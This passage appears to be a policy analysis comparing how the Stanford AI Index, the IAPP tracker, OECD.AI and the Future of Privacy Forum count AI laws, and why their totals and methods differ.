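Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) shows how much the keyword rule matters. Two people rated each law's relevance to AI as high, medium or low, and a third settled disagreements. The report illustrates the ratings with three American laws:

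| Law | Relevance | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training Act | High | Requires AI training programmes for federal agency workers |
| National Defense Authorization Act for 2022 | Medium | Sections on AI in a much broader defence law |
| Energy and Water appropriations act for 2019 | Low | A passing mention, mainly about workforce training |

Of the 28 laws passed in 2023, two rated high, 18 rated medium, and the remaining eight only mentioned AI. The high rating is close to the tracker's main-subject test, so under that test the AI Index would have reported about two new laws for 2023 instead of 28.

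The 2025 and 2026 reports no longer include these ratings, but the 2025 report describes a few of the laws it counted. One is a 2021 French law on access to cultural works online. It counts as AI-related for 2024 because an amendment that year allowed the media regulator to use AI to detect piracy. Another is a Latvian law on election campaigns, which now requires disclosure of AI-generated content in paid political advertising. Both are laws on other subjects with AI provisions added, and the tracker could easily miss such changes.

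The keyword rule can also undercount, because the search would miss a law that regulates "automated decisions" without using the words "artificial intelligence". Stanford HAI acknowledges that large laws combining many bills also count only once.

### Why the totals do not form a series

The last three reports cover different places, and the 2026 report also uses a new method.

| Report | Places searched | Laws in the latest year | Total since 2016 |
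|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 128 countries, Hong Kong and Macao | 28 in 2023 | 148 |
| 2025 | 114 countries, Hong Kong and Macao | 40 in 2024 | 204 |
| 2026 | G20 countries | 11 in 2025 | 96 |

The 2026 report prints no total, so the figure of 96 is the sum of its country figures.

The total rose by 56 between the 2024 and 2025 reports, but countries passed only 40 laws in 2024. The other 16 must come from revisions to earlier years. The figure for 2023 rose from 28 to 30, which accounts for two of them. The figure for 2022 was 39 in the 2024 report and must have risen to at least 41, because the 2025 report ranks 2022 above 2024.

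Stanford HAI's count probably increased between the reports because the team found laws that earlier searches had missed. Russia's total, for instance, doubled from 10 to 20, although the country passed only seven of these laws in 2024. Stanford HAI attributes the difference to its smaller sample, since it could no longer access some countries' legislative databases. But the team removed 14 places, including Colombia, Georgia and Sri Lanka, and added none, which cannot explain an increase.

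Subtracting one report's total from the next therefore gives the wrong number of new laws. The annual figures within a single report are a better guide because they share a method and a list of countries.

### The new method of 2026

For Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the team worked with Digital Policy Alert, a project that monitors digital regulation. The new search is largely automated, and the report's appendix describes four stages:

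1. An AI agent visits a fixed list of legislative websites in the G20 countries. It searches in the local language for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm".
2. Google's Gemini model reads each document, judges whether it is AI-relevant legislation and identifies its type, such as a statute, regulation or strategy. The system discards documents below a set level of relevance.
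3. The model reads the remaining texts again and records details such as the sectors they affect, their legal status and their official number, which helps to remove duplicates.
4. It extracts passages from each law to support these classifications.

Staff at the AI Index then check every law that the system proposes to include. The appendix does not state how relevant a law must be to count, so an outsider could not easily repeat the work. The older keyword search was cruder but easier to reproduce.

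The new method changed some countries' totals dramatically. The table compares them with the count made from the tracker.

| Country | AI Index, 2016–24 (2025 report) | AI Index, 2016–25 (2026 report) | Tracker count, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 27 | 25 | 3 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| UK | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 | No entry |
| China | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A cumulative total should fall only if a country repeals laws, and Russia is very unlikely to have repealed 15 in a year. Stanford HAI warns in a footnote that the numbers may differ from the previous report's because the method has changed.

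Most of the fall from 204 to 96 comes from dropping countries outside the G20. Portugal, Belgium and Spain alone had 49 laws in the 2025 report. But the new method also seems stricter. Nine of the 15 places with the most laws in the 2025 report were G20 countries, and together they had 101 laws by the end of 2024. The 2026 figures imply only 85 laws for the whole G20 by the same date.

The change is easy to miss in charts that reuse the data. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) covers 116 places and counts any law with "artificial intelligence" in its title or text. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) has almost the same title but covers only the G20 and uses the new method. Someone who compared the two charts might wrongly conclude that the number of AI laws worldwide had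 fallen by more than a hundred.

China is the exception, with a smaller number in the AI Index than in the count from the tracker. Its five laws in the tracker count are all regulations, while the AI Index focuses on acts of the legislature. The 2026 AI Index report lists one AI-related law each for China, Canada and India. This ranking is a poor measure of how heavily China regulates AI.

### Mentions in parliament are a separate count

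The AI Index has also counted mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, which produces much larger numbers. It reported 2,175 mentions across 80 countries in 2023, up from 1,247 in 2022. These mentions come from debates, most of which never lead to a law.

According to the appendix of the 2025 report, the team counted "mentions" by the number of parliamentary sessions in which the term came up, so a session with fifty mentions counted once. For China, the team could search only the annual government work report, because the National People's Congress does not publish full proceedings.

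The 2025 report put the number for 2024 at 1,889, in 75 places. That was a rise of 21% from 2023, because the same report revised the 2023 figure from 2,175 to 1,557. The 2026 policy chapter no longer includes this series.

### What the OECD counts

The OECD's AI Policy Observatory (OECD.AI) keeps a database of national AI policies. Each entry is a "policy initiative", which can be a strategy, a research fund, a public body, a skills programme, a guideline or a regulation. One country can therefore have dozens of initiatives without having passed an AI law.

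Governments supply much of the information through national contacts, and the OECD edits it. The database can therefore include programmes that an outside researcher might never find. This reliance on national contacts probably also makes countries with diligent contacts look more active than others.

The OECD has described the database as holding more than 1,000 initiatives from about 70 countries and territories. That description is a few years old, so the current total is probably higher. Both totals count initiatives rather than laws. The OECD appears to group regulation with guidance, so filtering the database by type of policy would still leave binding rules mixed with voluntary ones.

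The OECD database resembles the tracker's AI-specific column more than it does the AI Index, because the database and the column both list strategies and guidelines alongside statutes. The tracker is more selective, and its compilers choose the entries themselves.

### South Korea in all three sources

South Korea shows how one country can have several correct totals. The count from the tracker includes one enacted South Korean AI law, the AI Basic Act.

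The AI Index counts 11 AI-related laws in South Korea by the end of 2023, before the country had a general AI statute. Three of them date from that year. The total was 13 a year later and 17 in the 2026 report, second only to the US. The index counts the AI Basic Act, which the 2026 report lists as a "Framework Act", as one law, the same as a statute that deals with AI in a single clause.

The OECD would count the Act as one of many initiatives, alongside the national AI strategy and any funding programmes the government has reported.

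A lawyer who asks whether South Korea has a general AI law needs only the first of these totals. The 17 laws are more useful to a researcher who wants to know how often the country's parliament legislates on AI. For a civil servant looking for a funding scheme to copy, the OECD is the place to start.

### Federal bills and state laws in the US

The 2024 and 2025 AI Index reports count proposed laws only for the US. The 2025 report counts 221 AI-related bills that members of Congress proposed in 2024, and Congress passed four. The tracker's January 2026 edition lists two pending federal bills. The IAPP's short list is easier to read, but it cannot show how much legislation members of Congress propose. The AI Index also revised its count of bills proposed in 2023, from 181 in the 2024 report to 171 in the 2025 report.

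States have passed far more laws than Congress. The AI Index counts 49 state laws in 2023, 131 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, or 330 in three years. California has passed 62 since 2016, while Missouri and Rhode Island have passed none.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts far fewer laws for the same three years. Its *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists 27 enacted laws in 14 states, plus one federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The list includes only laws with direct or indirect implications for private companies that develop or deploy AI.

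Two laws from 2024 show the effect of this criterion. A Massachusetts law, which the AI Index counts, provides $1.26 billion for information technology, including $25 million for AI in state government. It places no obvious duty on AI companies. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to offer free detection tools and label AI-generated content, with a fine of $5,000 per violation. A company's lawyers need to know about the California law but can probably ignore the Massachusetts one.

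The AI Index's state figures also depend on its sources. The 2024 report counted 38 state laws for 2023, and the figure later rose to 49, most likely because the team began adding laws from a tracker run by the firm MultiState, even if they did not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The 2026 report is inconsistent about this. Stanford HAI writes in the policy chapter that only laws with the phrase count, but writes in the appendix that the team also used MultiState's list.

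The IAPP, the AI Index and the Future of Privacy Forum all list the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the count based on the IAPP tracker excludes it.

### The sources share material

The tracker, the AI Index and OECD.AI are not independent of one another. In the IAPP tracker's January 2026 edition, the link for Argentina's National AI Plan leads to a file that OECD.AI stores in a folder of policy initiatives. The entries for Brazil, Japan and Turkey appear to contain similar links.

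Stanford HAI also named OECD.AI as a source for the 2024 AI Index report's list of national strategies, and linked to OECD copies of the strategies of Peru, Poland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

The tracker and the AI Index are also directly connected. For Argentina's 2025 bill on personal data in AI systems, the IAPP links to Digital Policy Alert, which now supplies the AI Index's law count. The AI Index links to an IAPP article as its source for Italy's AI law in its timeline for 2025.

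Borrowing of this kind is normal, and a stored copy of a strategy is often more reliable than a government link that may break. But if all three sources list the same strategy, that may be only one piece of evidence. The risk is smaller for the AI Index's counts of enacted laws, because its searches start from legislatures' websites.

### Choosing a source

Each source is good at answering a different question.

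| Question | Source | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI laws and policies matter in a particular country? | IAPP tracker | Covers only 29 jurisdictions, and some entries are out of date |
| Are legislatures dealing with AI more often? | AI Index, using one report at a time | Gives a minor provision the same weight as a major statute |
| What are governments doing about AI besides passing laws? | OECD.AI | Depends partly on what governments report |
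| Which US state laws affect AI companies? | Future of Privacy Forum | Leaves out laws that concern only the government's own use of AI |
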